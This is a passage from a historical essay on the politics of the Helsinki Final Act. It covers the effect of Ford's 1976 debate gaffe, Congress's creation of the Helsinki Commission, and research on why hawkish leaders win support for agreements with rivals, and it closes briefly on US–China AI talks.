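About 23,000 of the more than 81 million voters could have kept Ford in office by switching their votes to him. He would still have lost the national popular vote by more than 1.5 million votes.

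Time reported that people of East European descent made up at least 10 per cent of the population in seven large states, including Wisconsin. If they cast 10 per cent of Wisconsin's 2.1 million votes, or about 210,000, then one in twelve of them switching from Ford to Carter would have been enough to produce Carter's margin there. If offended Ford supporters stayed at home instead, it would have taken about one in six, because each abstention changes the margin by one vote rather than two.

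Ohio was not on the magazine's list, though Cleveland had large Polish, Hungarian and Slovak communities. Even if East European Americans cast only 5 per cent of the state's 4.1 million votes, one in 37 of them switching candidates would have been enough to decide the result there.

The debate could easily have caused shifts this small, but to show that it did, one would need to know how these voters would have behaved otherwise, and the evidence for that is thin. Time reported that they had been moving towards Ford before the debate, partly because of Carter's position on abortion, and that Ford's remark about Poland abruptly stopped the drift. Time relied on politicians and community leaders, several of them Democrats. Most of these voters were registered Democrats, and some would probably have gone back to their party as the election approached, whatever Ford had said.

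The results in the seven states are also inconclusive. Ford carried Michigan, Illinois, New Jersey and Connecticut, and lost New York, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. He would probably have lost more of these states if East European voters had turned against him heavily and uniformly, but a small shift could have gone unnoticed in all seven.

The remark may have done as much damage among people with no ties to Eastern Europe, who thought a president should know where Soviet troops were stationed. RealClearPublicAffairs argues that it slowed Ford's momentum and may have lost him the election, and Bunk's *The Debate Gaffe That Changed American History* states that it did. The national polls make such confidence hard to justify. Carter led by 33 points in July, according to a book excerpt published by LibraryAware, though that was just after his party's convention, when candidates usually get a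 temporary lift. He won by two points, and Gallup's last poll before the election had Ford one point ahead. Ford evidently regained most of any support he lost in the week after the debate, though he might have finished slightly better without that setback.

In an election this close, anything that moved 23,000 votes in the right two states was decisive, in the sense that Ford would have won without it. Many things meet that test. When Reagan was accused of losing Ford the election by challenging him for the nomination, he blamed both Congress, for holding up campaign funds, and a film about Watergate that had returned to six hundred cinemas two weeks before the vote. He and his accusers could all have been right. The Final Act could therefore have been decisive even if its effect was small.

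Ford's pardon of Nixon and the weak economy probably had much larger effects on the result. Ford pardoned Nixon in September 1974 for any crimes Nixon had committed as president, and Ford's approval rating fell by about twenty points. PBS's *Debating Our Destiny* describes voters as still angry about the pardon when the debates began two years later. Unemployment had fallen from its peak in spring 1975 but was still 7.5 per cent in March 1976, according to the White House. Carter raised the economy even in a debate about foreign policy, saying that a country weak at home could not be strong abroad. The pardon and the economy gave voters in every state a reason to reject Ford, whether or not he made a mistake on television.

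Snyder concludes that the controversy over the Final Act contributed to Ford's defeat. That seems right, but its effect was clearest in the Republican contest, where it gave Reagan one of his best lines and Ford's managers accepted the plank to avoid a fight. In November it probably hurt Ford less than the pardon or the economy did, and he might have won despite it if he had corrected himself when Frankel gave him the chance.

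## How Congress created the Helsinki Commission

While Ford was defending the Final Act against Reagan in the spring of 1976, Congress passed a bill to monitor compliance with it. The bill came from the same distrust that had made the signing unpopular. The House Committee on International Relations recalled in its report, included in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *6/3/76 S2679 Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe* (1976), the fear that Washington would give in to Soviet demands while Moscow ignored the human rights passages. Nobody could undo the signing by then, so Congress created a commission to record whether Moscow complied.

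### Two New Jersey Republicans

Millicent Fenwick, a New Jersey Republican in her first year in the House, visited the Soviet Union with a congressional delegation in August 1975, the month the Final Act was signed. She met Jews the government had refused to let emigrate, and dissidents including the physicist Yuri Orlov. Soviet newspapers had just printed the whole Final Act, including the humanitarian articles, according to a history of the dissident movement held by the National Security Archive. Soviet citizens could therefore quote their government's promises back to it.

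*The Helsinki Process* (2019), a history by the Helsinki Commission's staff, says that the visiting members of Congress came to share the dissidents' view of the Final Act as an opportunity, and concluded that Washington needed an agency to defend the people monitoring compliance with the Act. This account compresses events a little, because the first Soviet monitoring group did not exist until the following May. Fenwick introduced a bill to create a monitoring commission on 9 September, less than six weeks after the signing. Ninety-six members of the House eventually joined in sponsoring 13 identical bills.

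Clifford Case, a Republican senator from the same state, introduced a similar bill on 17 November. The Soviet government had just refused to let the physicist Andrei Sakharov travel to Oslo to collect the Nobel Peace Prize. Case said monitoring would at least provide a way to measure compliance and draw international attention to it, though he did not promise that it would improve Soviet conduct. He said the State and Defense Departments would watch the parts of the Final Act that concerned them, but human rights too often seemed "of only secondary concern to the executive branch".

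Many of the organisations that the House committee listed as supporters of the proposed commission had opposed the Final Act a year earlier. They included the Joint Baltic American National Committee, the Polish American Congress, the Hungarian Freedom Fighters' Federation, and the Veterans of Foreign Wars. Edward Derwinski again testified on the Baltic groups' side. The publishers' association, the Federation of American Scientists and two organisations campaigning for Soviet Jews also backed the bill.

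These groups could support the bill without changing their minds about Helsinki. People who expected Moscow to break its promises had as much reason to want its compliance monitored as people who hoped it would keep them. This made the bill easier to support than either the signing or a boycott of the signing, and may explain why both hardline anti-communists and supporters of détente backed it.

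The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved Case's bill in April 1976 without dissent, and the full Senate passed it on 5 May. The House then passed its own version by 240 votes to 95, as JTA reported. An audit published nine years later, GAO's *Helsinki Commission* (1985), said that Congress had endorsed the bill unanimously, which cannot be right. (The GAO, or General Accounting Office, was Congress's own auditing agency.)

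### What the law set up

The House changed the proposal considerably, and its version became law.

| | Senate committee's bill | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the House | 4, two from each party | 6, four from the majority and two from the minority |
| Senators | 4, two from each party | 6, four from the majority and two from the minority |
| Officials | One each from State, Defense and Commerce | The same |
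| Money | None | Up to $350,000 a year |

The Senate committee's bill would have given the two parties equal numbers of seats. The House version gave the Democrats, who controlled both chambers, eight of the twelve congressional seats. It also let the Speaker choose the chairman from among the House members. Two Republicans had written the bills, but the chairmanship went to Dante Fascell, the Florida Democrat who had chaired the House hearing on the conference in May 1975.

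The law required the Commission to monitor actions that showed "compliance with or violation of" the Final Act, with particular attention to Basket Three. The Commission could subpoena witnesses and documents and put witnesses under oath. It could also hire staff outside the civil service rules, so it could recruit people for their languages and contacts. In 1984, eight of its eleven professional staff had a working knowledge of Russian.

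Senator Claiborne Pell, a Rhode Island Democrat, added a requirement that the president send the Commission a detailed report every six months on what the signatories had done to keep or break their promises. It was possibly the most useful part of the law, because State Department officials who preferred to raise violations quietly now had to describe them in a document that Congress could publish. Fascell passed the State Department's *First Semiannual Report on the Implementation of the Helsinki Final Act* (1976) to the House committee, which printed it that December.

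Pell also gave the Commission a second job, to encourage trade and exchanges between East and West. The Commission did much less of this, which its staff later blamed on the bad relations that followed the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979.

The law set no date for the Commission to end. The House committee had written that the Commission's survival after 1977 would depend on international events and on whether the Commission found that it could do its job. But in February 1977 the staff director told Fascell that the Commission would continue until Congress abolished it or it ended its activities "by its own actions". In 1978 Congress raised the spending limit to $550,000.

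### The objections, and why nobody urged a veto

The State Department had opposed the bill since January. Robert McCloskey wrote on its behalf to both foreign affairs committees that the department was already doing the Commission's proposed work. It had told its embassies in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe to report regularly on compliance, and it was exchanging information with the NATO allies. It had also obtained visas that let American journalists leave and re-enter the Soviet Union, and had cited the Final Act when it gave Moscow its latest list of divided families. McCloskey doubted that the Commission could add much, and complained that its "extraordinary composition", with legislators and officials sitting together, made it poorly suited to guiding American efforts.

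Although McCloskey could point to real activity, and the journalists' visas were a concrete result, his letter mostly missed Case's point. Case accepted that the department was watching, but he doubted that it would say much in public about what it saw, or give human rights much weight when they conflicted with other business. Kissinger's record gave Case good reason for both doubts.

After Congress passed the bill, the president's budget office asked each department for its opinion, but the most serious objections were its own. It disliked making the president report to the Commission, which it called a hybrid that would do a congressional committee's work with officials among its members. On 28 May it warned Ford that an organisation "outside the President's effective control", with its own money, staff and subpoena power, "could become a forum for criticizing the actions of foreign governments".

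This prediction was accurate. The budget office saw criticism of foreign governments as a risk of embarrassment, but the bill's supporters wanted the Commission to criticise them, and Case considered this the purpose of the bill.

The Justice Department questioned whether the Commission was constitutional, because leaders of Congress would choose twelve of the fifteen commissioners and the Constitution generally requires the president to appoint officers of the United States. In January the Supreme Court had decided *Buckley v. Valeo*, which stopped Congress from appointing the members of an agency that enforced election law. The department concluded that the Commission was constitutional because it would only collect information and pass it to Congress. The case was named for James Buckley, a senator from New York who testified on the bill and became one of the first commissioners.

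The department also thought it "somewhat anomalous" to give a non-binding declaration its own statutory monitor when other human rights agreements had a firmer legal basis. The objection is fair as a legal point, but the United States had not ratified the two main United Nations covenants on human rights, so it was badly placed to criticize Moscow over them. A non-binding promise also arguably needs a monitor more than a binding one does, because publicity is nearly the only penalty for breaking it.

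In the end, none of the departments recommended a veto. The Defense Department said Ford should sign the bill. The State Department advised him to sign it or let it become law without his signature, because of its "overwhelming Congressional support". The budget office recommended approval for the same reason, and because the Justice Department had found no constitutional obstacle. The Commerce Department still saw merit in the administration's case against the bill, but warned that a veto might look like evidence of "a callous Administration attitude toward the question of human rights".

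The House vote shows they were right to be cautious. Overriding a veto requires two thirds of the members voting in each chamber, and almost 72 per cent of those voting in the House had supported the bill. A veto would have drawn attention to Ford's weakest subject in the middle of a campaign, and Congress would probably have overridden it. Ford's adviser Myron Kuropas had suggested in March that supporting the bill might help repair relations with ethnic groups.

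Ford had until Saturday 5 June to decide whether to sign the bill. California, Ohio and New Jersey held their primaries the following Tuesday. None of the memoranda mentions the primaries, but the White House staff saw some political value in the bill. Max Friedersdorf recommended having Case and Fenwick present when Ford signed, and another aide asked for advance notice so he could telephone people with the news. Ford signed on 3 June, and the bill became Public Law 94-304. The chairman of the National Conference on Soviet Jewry welcomed the law, saying that the Soviet signature should not remain "an empty gesture of detente", according to JTA's *NCSJ Welcomes Rights Monitors*.

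### Information from Moscow

On 12 May 1976, the day after the House committee approved the bill, Yuri Orlov announced that he and several friends had formed a group in Moscow to monitor the Final Act. They called it the Public Group to Promote Observance of the Helsinki Agreements in the USSR, but it became better known as the Moscow Helsinki Group. According to *A Dialogue on Human Rights* (Finch, 2012), this group and the Helsinki Commission gave Soviet dissidents and American legislators their first direct line of communication about human rights.

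Before then, dissidents had mostly reached the West through American reporters in Moscow. Reporters could mix with ordinary Russians more freely than diplomats could, and they had their own complaints about Soviet censorship and intimidation. The Commission gained some of this experience through its deputy staff director, Alfred Friendly Jr., who had written about Soviet affairs for *Newsweek*.

The new channel worked roughly like this:

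1. The Moscow group collected complaints from prisoners' families, religious believers, national minorities and people whom the government would not let emigrate.
2. It wrote these up as reports, each citing the promise that it believed the government had broken, and got them to the West.
3. The Commission translated and published selected documents, and took evidence from witnesses who had left the country.
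4. Radio Liberty and Voice of America used the Commission's material in their broadcasts, so Soviet listeners could hear about cases that their own newspapers would not print.

The Commission also had sources that the dissidents lacked. The State Department sent it cables from American embassies, and its staff interviewed recent emigrants in Israel and elsewhere. By 1984 it was mailing its publications to 2,308 people and institutions. Its American allies included Freedom House and Helsinki Watch, a private group founded by publishers and lawyers in New York in 1978, which later grew into Human Rights Watch. These organisations gave the Commission information, publicised its findings, and lobbied Congress for it.

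On 3 June 1977, its first anniversary, the Commission devoted its thirteenth public hearing to the Moscow group, several of whose members were by then in prison. Fascell called the group's members the first people to use the Final Act as an instrument for human rights (Helsinki Commission, 1977).

The Commission heard mainly from people who opposed the Soviet government or wanted to leave, which could give it a distorted picture of Soviet life. Peter Osnos, who reported from Moscow for the *Washington Post*, argued that American journalists had created such a distortion by giving too much attention to a movement of at most a few hundred people. This problem mattered less for the Commission's main purpose, because whether a court had jailed a man for his beliefs did not depend on how many of his neighbours shared them.

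Another drawback, according to Finch, is that a home-grown movement came to depend on American help for its survival. The Soviet authorities could then present its members as agents of a foreign power. But the dissidents had turned abroad partly because their own government did not listen to them.

### The study mission and the conflict with Kissinger

On 5 November 1976, three days after Ford lost the election, commissioners Fascell, Pell, Fenwick, Jonathan Bingham and Paul Simon set out to ask European governments how the Final Act was being carried out. By 23 November they had visited 18 of the signatory countries between them. Yugoslavia was the only communist state among the 18, because every member of the Warsaw Pact refused to let the commissioners in. The Helsinki Commission's *Report of the Study Mission to Europe* (1976) called this refusal contrary to the spirit of Helsinki.

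European officials told the mission that the Final Act had already achieved more than they had expected. None claimed significant progress, except in reuniting families from certain communist countries. But they could now raise divided families, journalists' working conditions and even the treatment of minorities with communist governments that had previously refused to discuss them. In East Germany, thousands of people had applied to emigrate, many of them quoting the Final Act. Some officials said they knew of junior communist functionaries who had advised their superiors that the Final Act ruled out a proposed measure.

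The commissioners admitted that some of this was second-hand, and the last claim is almost impossible to check. The officials had also negotiated the Final Act, so they had reason to think well of it. The exiles are more interesting witnesses. Andrei Sinyavsky, a writer who had spent years in Soviet camps for publishing his work abroad, said he wept when he first read the text because he thought the West was abandoning Eastern Europe again. He came to the opposite view when he reread it, provided that Western governments insisted that it be honored. But several exiles gave details suggesting that emigration had become harder and more dangerous than ever.

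The mission's findings were awkward for Kissinger, who was still Secretary of State. The commissioners wrote that Europeans heard little from Washington about the Final Act outside NATO's political committee, and noticed little American interest in it. Many Europeans recalled how hard they had worked to get the United States a place at the conference.

Kissinger's State Department had objected to a stronger role for Congress in foreign policy and to giving human rights more weight in dealings with Moscow, according to the Commission's staff history. The three officials who were supposed to sit on the Commission took little part at first. Ford did not appoint them until 12 October, four months after signing the law. They did not join the commissioners' visits to individual capitals. The members from Commerce and Defense attended only the joint sessions in Brussels and London, and Monroe Leigh,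 the State Department's legal adviser, attended only the one in Brussels.

In its 15 recommendations, the mission asked for a free exchange of information with the State Department and a commitment from the Secretary of State to protest strongly about the refused visas. These requests suggest the commissioners were not confident of getting either. They also wanted a role in preparing for the review meeting in Belgrade, the first of the follow-up conferences promised in the Final Act.

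The quarrel eased when Jimmy Carter became president in January 1977 and made human rights a central theme of his foreign policy. At a Commission event in 2005, Kissinger admitted that he had not originally expected the Helsinki provisions to have the scope and impact they later acquired.

### Congress at the negotiating table

The Belgrade meeting ran from 4 October 1977 to 9 March 1978. Eight commissioners and 14 of their staff served in the American delegation. They drafted and delivered speeches, advised on tactics, wrote cables to Washington, held press conferences, and led the American side in two of the working groups. At the preparatory talks in the summer of 1977, Commission staff had filled three of the seven American places.

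Congress had not provided for any of this in the law. The Commission took the work on because it hoped to gain expertise and influence, and State Department professionals resisted at first. On 10 March 1977 the new Secretary of State, Cyrus Vance, wrote to Fascell that the Commission's staff could attend meetings with other governments but would have to follow Vance's instructions. One senior diplomat later told the GAO's auditors that the staff had behaved too independently in the early days, but the staff director disagreed.

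The arrangement also weakened the Justice Department's reason for approving the bill. The department had seen no constitutional problem because the commissioners would only gather information, much as a congressional committee does. But within eighteen months, people who answered to members of Congress were conducting diplomacy. The GAO reported that this had attracted criticism. Nobody its auditors consulted wanted to change the Helsinki Commission's arrangement, but some warned against copying it in other areas of foreign policy.

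Before Belgrade, European officials had advised the commissioners to bring detailed evidence but not to grandstand, because the communist governments might walk out of the whole process. Arthur Goldberg, the former Supreme Court justice who led the American delegation, took a harder line than many allies liked and named individual prisoners. The communist governments stayed, but the closing document needed every participant's consent. It was very short, did not mention human rights, and committed the participants to little except meeting again in Madrid in 1980.

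Belgrade achieved almost nothing as a negotiation, but it was roughly the public review Case had asked for. The Soviet delegation had to listen to months of complaints about how its government treated its own citizens, and it then agreed to another such meeting in Madrid. The Commission pressed for more of this criticism there, and in September 1979 its leaders asked the State Department to tell the allies that the United States would raise specific names and cases.

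### Did publicity make repression worse?

In February 1977 the Soviet police arrested Orlov and another member of his group, Alexander Ginzburg, along with two leaders of its Ukrainian counterpart. They arrested Anatoly Shcharansky in March. In 1978 Soviet courts sentenced Orlov to seven years in a labour camp, Ginzburg to eight, and Shcharansky to thirteen years in prison and camps. The few members still free closed the Moscow group in September 1982.

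Critics of the review meetings argued that public accusation made life harder for the people it was meant to help. State Department officials had similarly believed since at least the early 1960s that intervention by the American government would only isolate persecuted groups further from Soviet society, and that private organisations should raise such cases instead. Public accusation could also make a government reluctant to release a prisoner it might have freed quietly, because the release would look like giving in to Washington.

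Vladimir Bukovsky answered this argument before the Commission on 23 February 1977, within weeks of the arrests. The Helsinki Commission's *Implementation of the Helsinki Accords* (1977) lists him as a former Soviet political prisoner. He had last been sentenced to seven years' imprisonment and five of exile for telling American reporters what he had seen in prisons and psychiatric hospitals. The Soviet government had released him two months before he appeared, in exchange for a Chilean communist.

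Bukovsky (1977), in *Statement to the U.S. Helsinki Commission*, predicted that some people in the West would now say, "It is better not to anger the Soviet leaders," and said that Moscow was counting on this. He thought the arrests showed that Soviet leaders feared rising opposition and its foreign support, and that if Western governments lost patience after a few failed attempts, they would reward the people who had made the arrests. He wanted Western governments to raise the cases at Belgrade, demand access to camps and trials, and make trade depend on compliance, as Congress had already tied trade to emigration through the Jackson–Vanik amendment.

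Other witnesses agreed with him. JTA's *U.S., European Allies Urged to Protest Against the Soviet Trials* (1978) reports that William Korey of the Jewish organisation B'nai B'rith told the Commission on 12 July 1978, while Ginzburg and Shcharansky were on trial, that the United States and its European allies should make a "strong, vigorous and sustained" protest. The Helsinki Commission's *Implementation Of The Helsinki Accords Vol. VI* records a hearing at which the lawyers Edward Bennett Williams and Alan Dershowitz, who represented Ginzburg and Shcharansky in the United States, appeared. The GAO found that Soviet and East European activists who testified seemed unanimous that the Helsinki process had eased their situation.

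That unanimity is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most of these witnesses had got out, and anyone who thought American attention had lengthened his sentence was unlikely to testify in Washington. The audit was also tilted towards the Commission. Fascell had requested it, the GAO handled the Commission's payroll, and the four private organisations the auditors consulted were all active in Helsinki affairs.

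The timing does not clearly support either side. The police made the February arrests before the Commission opened its human rights hearings, so the hearings did not cause them, though the Moscow group's earlier publicity may have. The number of people allowed to leave the Soviet Union more than tripled between 1975 and 1979, while Americans were complaining loudly, but by 1983 it had fallen to less than 5 per cent of the 1979 level. Emigration seems to have followed relations between the two governments more closely than the volume of criticism.

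The Commission's casework suggests that criticism worked best when Washington also had something to offer. By 1984 its staff had about 3,500 open cases, of which more than 700 concerned political prisoners and most of the rest concerned people trying to emigrate. The staff estimated that about 1,800 other cases had ended successfully, most of them Romanian. State Department officials attributed this partly to Romania's wish to keep its low American tariffs. The Soviet Union had no such tariffs to lose and refused even to accept the Commission's lists formally.

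Publicity probably increased the danger for the monitors. But they had chosen to publish their reports and asked the West to repeat them, and Bukovsky had gone to prison for doing something similar. It would have been odd for American officials to keep quiet for the sake of people who were asking them to speak. This argument is harder to apply to a family waiting for an exit visa, which had not chosen to join a dispute between two governments.

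### The Commission in 2026

Fifty years after Ford signed the law, the Commission still monitors compliance with the Final Act and the many later commitments that grew out of it. It now has nine senators, nine representatives and three officials. In 1995 the conference became a permanent body, the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe (OSCE), which now has 57 member states. The Commission covers all of them, including the United States, but pays most attention to severe and persistent violations, usually in Russia and other formerly communist countries, according to the Helsinki Commission's *Our History*.

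The commission's members and staff hold hearings, observe elections, and join American delegations to OSCE meetings. They also work on human trafficking, corruption, antisemitism and Russia's war against Ukraine. Cardin (2016), a former chairman, said in a speech to the Senate, *40th Anniversary of the U.S. Helsinki Commission*, that no other country had a comparable body.

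## Which leaders can win support for agreements with a rival

Ford seemed well placed to sign an agreement with Moscow, but he got little benefit from his record. He was a Republican, and as his party's leader in the House he had pressed Lyndon Johnson to fight harder in Vietnam. Many people expect a hawk, a leader known for toughness toward a rival, to find it easier to make peace than a dove, a leader known for conciliation. The usual example is Richard Nixon, a lifelong anti-communist who gained politically from visiting Beijing in 1972. Political scientists have tested this idea with surveys and treaty histories, and most of their evidence supports it.

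### Why voters trust a hawk's agreement

Most voters can't judge an agreement with a rival for themselves. They haven't seen the intelligence, and few will read sixty pages of diplomatic text, so they consider who is recommending it. They infer that a deal is probably sound if a hawk accepts it, because hawks are reluctant to sign anything, while a dove likes agreements and might sign a bad one.

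Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, turned this argument into a mathematical model of arms control. They assume that a politician's satisfaction with military spending is

U = (1 − m) + γ × m / (m + r)

where m is the share of national resources spent on arms and r is the rival's share. The first part is what remains for spending at home. The second is influence abroad, which depends on how the two countries' forces compare. Hawks care more about influence abroad, so they have a higher γ.

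Suppose the home country spends 20 per cent of its resources on arms and the rival spends 10, and a treaty would halve both. With γ at 0.9 for the hawk and 0.4 for the dove, the formula gives these values:

| | No treaty | Both sides comply | The rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 1.40 | 1.50 | 1.35 |
| Dove | 1.07 | 1.17 | 1.10 |

Hawkish and dovish presidents both prefer a treaty that the rival will honour. If the rival cheats, a hawk is worse off than with no treaty, so a hawk who expected cheating would refuse to sign. A dove would still be better off with the treaty, because the dove wanted to spend less on arms anyway. A senator who knows less than the president about the rival's intentions can therefore treat a hawk's signature, but not a dove's, as evidence that the rival will comply.

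### What the surveys found

The political scientists Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks ran the best-known experimental test. They report a series of survey experiments in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019) and describe the main one in a 2018 article for general readers.

In April and May 2017, researchers asked a representative sample of 1,200 US citizens to imagine a President Richards in 2027, when relations with China were very tense and the Arctic was a flash point. They randomly varied whether Richards was known as a hawk or a dove, and whether he was a Republican or a Democrat. Half the respondents then read that he had withdrawn troops from the Arctic and cancelled military exercises there, and the other half read that he had kept to the existing policy.

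The conciliatory gesture raised disapproval of both leaders, by 35 percentage points for the dove and 12 for the hawk, so the hawk's advantage was 23 points. If the four groups had about 300 people each, the margin of error on that figure is roughly 11 points either way, which leaves the size of the advantage uncertain but makes it very unlikely to be zero.

Mattes and Weeks then told respondents how China had reacted and asked again. When China took advantage of the gesture, respondents punished both presidents, but punished the dove significantly more. When China responded with friendship, the hawk gained approval, but the dove was still less popular than if he had done nothing. Two findings from follow-up questions may explain the difference. Respondents were more confident that conciliation served the national interest when a hawk chose it, and they came to see the hawk as a moderate.

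Trager and Vavreck (2011) ran two large survey experiments on how the public judges presidents in international crises. Their paper, *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, similarly found that presidents have reasons to act against their party's reputation.

Richards received nothing in return for withdrawing his troops, so Mattes and Weeks tested a one-sided concession more than an agreement. Their result is therefore less useful for judging ordinary treaties, but it may apply fairly well to Helsinki, because Ford's critics described his trip as a one-sided concession.

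### What doves pay for a treaty

Dovish presidents do get arms treaties through the Senate, but Kreps and colleagues argue that they have to make extra concessions to do so, which they call a "ratification premium". Most senators take their lead from a few colleagues who specialise in defence. A dovish president can win over one of these specialists, usually by promising more military spending in areas the treaty doesn't cover, and the specialist then assures the other senators that the treaty is safe.

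In the model, senators can believe an endorsement even when they know the president made concessions to get it. The specialist knows whether the rival is likely to cheat and would demand much larger concessions to support a bad treaty. The other senators can see what the president conceded and judge the treaty accordingly.

Kreps and colleagues compare two pairs of agreements. Nixon's 1972 treaty limiting missile defences passed the Senate by 88 votes to 2. He had promised the military a new submarine and bomber, but Kissinger later said the administration was "determined to do anyway" what it had promised. Jimmy Carter had a harder time with the SALT II treaty of 1979. Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat whom colleagues trusted on defence, wanted military spending to grow by at least 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, while Carter had asked for 3. Carter offered about 4 per cent that December.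 Nunn was still not satisfied, and later that month the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, which ended any chance of Senate approval.

The later pair of treaties is closer in substance, with broadly similar terms. George W. Bush's 2002 treaty with Russia on nuclear warheads passed with no votes against it. For the New START treaty of 2010, Barack Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years to modernise the nuclear arsenal. He was mainly trying to persuade Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican, but Kyl withdrew his support anyway. Another Republican, Bob Corker, endorsed the treaty, and it passed by 71 votes to 26. Of the Republicans who voted, 32 per cent were in favour.

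This comparison covers only two pairs of treaties, and the circumstances differed within each pair. Between Bush's treaty and Obama's, Russia invaded Georgia in 2008 and American politics became more partisan. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot easily tell a senator who distrusts a treaty from one who wants to deny a president of the other party a success. Senators may have opposed Obama's treaty partly because he was a dove and partly because he was a Democrat.

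Ford did not need to offer anyone concessions for their support, because the Final Act required no vote. But as a result, he went to Helsinki without a prominent hawk to vouch for the agreement. In 1972, Henry Jackson had accepted Nixon's arms agreements after the White House backed his amendment demanding equal limits in the next one. Nobody made Jackson a comparable offer in 1975. Edward Derwinski came closest to endorsing the agreement, in return for a public assurance on the Baltic states, which was a very small concession by the standards of arms control. Ford lost much of the benefit when he left the assurance out of his departure speech.

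### Why Ford's record did not protect him

Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) point out in *No, Trump can’t count on a hawk’s advantage in making peace* that Republicans usually support a Republican president's deal, which protects him from attack on the right. Nixon's White House relied on this. In May 1972 Alexander Haig, Kissinger's deputy, warned that the Republican right would give Nixon real difficulties, but added that "they have nowhere else to go". In 1976 the Republican right could back Reagan, who was challenging President Ford for the party's nomination.

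A hawk facing a primary challenge also gains less from looking moderate. Mattes and Weeks found that conciliation made the hawk seem more moderate. That should help in a general election, but it was more likely to hurt Ford in a Republican primary against Reagan. Dick Cheney saw part of this problem in July 1975, when he argued that meeting Solzhenitsyn would help Ford win conservatives' trust.

Reagan's challenge explains why the Final Act hurt Ford so badly politically better than it explains why people objected to it in the first place. The critics included Jackson, who was a Democrat, and the *Washington Post*, which attacked the planned summit in April 1975, before Reagan became a candidate.

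Kissinger's reputation also made Ford's signature less persuasive as a hawk's endorsement. Voters can draw conclusions from a hawk's decision only if they think he made it himself. Jackson told them that Kissinger had "cajoled" Ford, and Reagan's supporters wrote their platform plank largely as an attack on Kissinger's policies. But Kissinger had also arranged Nixon's trip to China and helped negotiate the 1972 arms agreements, and Nixon won 49 states that autumn. Kissinger's association with concessions was therefore probably a smaller problem than the concessions themselves or the lack of visible gains in return.

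The lack of a visible gain was probably the most important of the three problems. The hawk in Mattes and Weeks's study gained approval only when respondents learned that China had reacted well. By November 1976, Ford's voters had no such news, and the Final Act's main benefits, if it had any, were years away. His own officials had also spent two years implying that the conference hardly mattered, and a hawk's support is much less reassuring when his staff say that a deal does little harm than when he says that it is good.

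### Reagan's missile treaty

Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington in December 1987. It banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and each side sent inspectors to verify the other's compliance. The Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5, with 91 per cent of voting Republicans in favour. Jesse Helms was one of the five who voted against it.

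| | Ford, 1975 | Reagan, 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Position in his party | Never elected president, soon to face Reagan | Twice elected, unable to run again |
| What Moscow gave | Promises on human rights and travel | More than twice as many missiles as Washington gave up |
| Checking | Mostly reports by dissidents, journalists and diplomats | Inspectors at missile sites |
| Vote in Congress | None | 93–5 in the Senate |

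Goldfien (2025) notes in *To Agree or Not to Agree* that Reagan had built part of his reputation as a hawk by attacking Ford's détente. Goldfien quotes the historian Melvyn Leffler, who thinks this reputation gave Reagan a flexibility with Moscow that other American politicians lacked. Approval of Reagan's Soviet policy rose sharply when he began to negotiate more actively, whereas approval of Carter's had fallen as Carter sought cooperation.

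But the treaty was also easier to defend than the Final Act, and the 1988 primaries offer a rough way to separate this advantage from Reagan's reputation as a hawk. Vice President George Bush, whom conservatives had never fully trusted, won the Republican nomination while supporting the treaty, which several of his rivals opposed. This suggests that a president's party can accept an agreement with a clear gain even when the candidate defending it is not much of a hawk, though Bush also benefited from Reagan's support for the treaty.

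### The leader on the other side

Gorbachev made Reagan's task easier. Goldfien cites polling from late 1987 in which twice as many Americans viewed Gorbachev favourably as unfavourably, and 60 per cent thought he was different from earlier Soviet leaders such as Brezhnev, with whom Ford had to deal.

Goldfien uses this case to qualify the older research, which mostly concerned elected leaders. He argues that hawks are better placed to make peace in democracies, where leaders must persuade voters, and that doves are better placed in autocracies, where leaders don't have to. A dove who faces no election can make bold offers and dismiss hardliners, as Gorbachev did when he replaced Gromyko as foreign minister. Foreign governments also have reason to prefer such a partner. Goldfien's other case is the peace between Egypt and Israel, which the dovish dictator Anwar Sadat made with the hawkish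 elected prime minister Menachem Begin.

Both cases ended in peace, so they can't show how often the same pairing fails, and Goldfien calls for a study of all international rivalries. He may also understate the dangers that autocratic doves face. Neither Sadat nor Gorbachev had to fear losing an election, but Islamist soldiers assassinated Sadat in 1981, and Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev in 1991.

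His argument still improves on the saying about Nixon by also considering the rival's leaders. He concludes that ending the West's present rivalries may take a fairly hawkish Western leader, but that dovish leaders in Moscow or Beijing "could be just as important".

### Imagined presidents and real campaigns

Real presidents choose when to negotiate. A cautious dove may try only when success looks likely, so the historical record may overstate doves' success. Mattes and Weeks avoided this problem with an experiment that assigned the president's reputation at random.

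Mattes and Weeks also gave respondents a fictional president, Richards, whose reputation nobody disputed. No rival candidate accused Richards of giving away the Arctic. A real campaign is partly a fight over the president's reputation, and Reagan spent the spring of 1976 telling Republicans that Ford was weak.

Everyone in the experiment also heard about the policy, which rarely happens in real life. Kreps and colleagues cite a Pew survey from December 2010, just before the vote on New START, in which 83 per cent of Americans said they had heard little or nothing about the treaty. In their article on Trump and North Korea, they add that partisan voters may reject a deal only because the other party's president made it, and that any gain in popularity may fade within weeks.

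A 12-point rise in disapproval in a survey also doesn't mean a 12-point loss in an election, since people who dislike one decision may still vote for the president who made it. A decision can also lose a president more votes than the survey suggests, if a small group cares about it more than anything else. A national sample of 1,200 would probably include only a few dozen Americans of East European descent, too few to show how the voters most angry about Helsinki would react.

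## The American politics of AI agreements with China

The American and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September 2026. Like the Final Act, the announcement is not legally binding, and President Trump did not need a vote in Congress to make it. It has caused far less anger than Helsinki did. Most of the distrust in Congress has been about whether American companies should sell advanced AI chips to China.

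### The talks since 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but issued no joint statement. In Lima that November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden left office two months later, and the two governments did not soon hold a second round of the Geneva talks.

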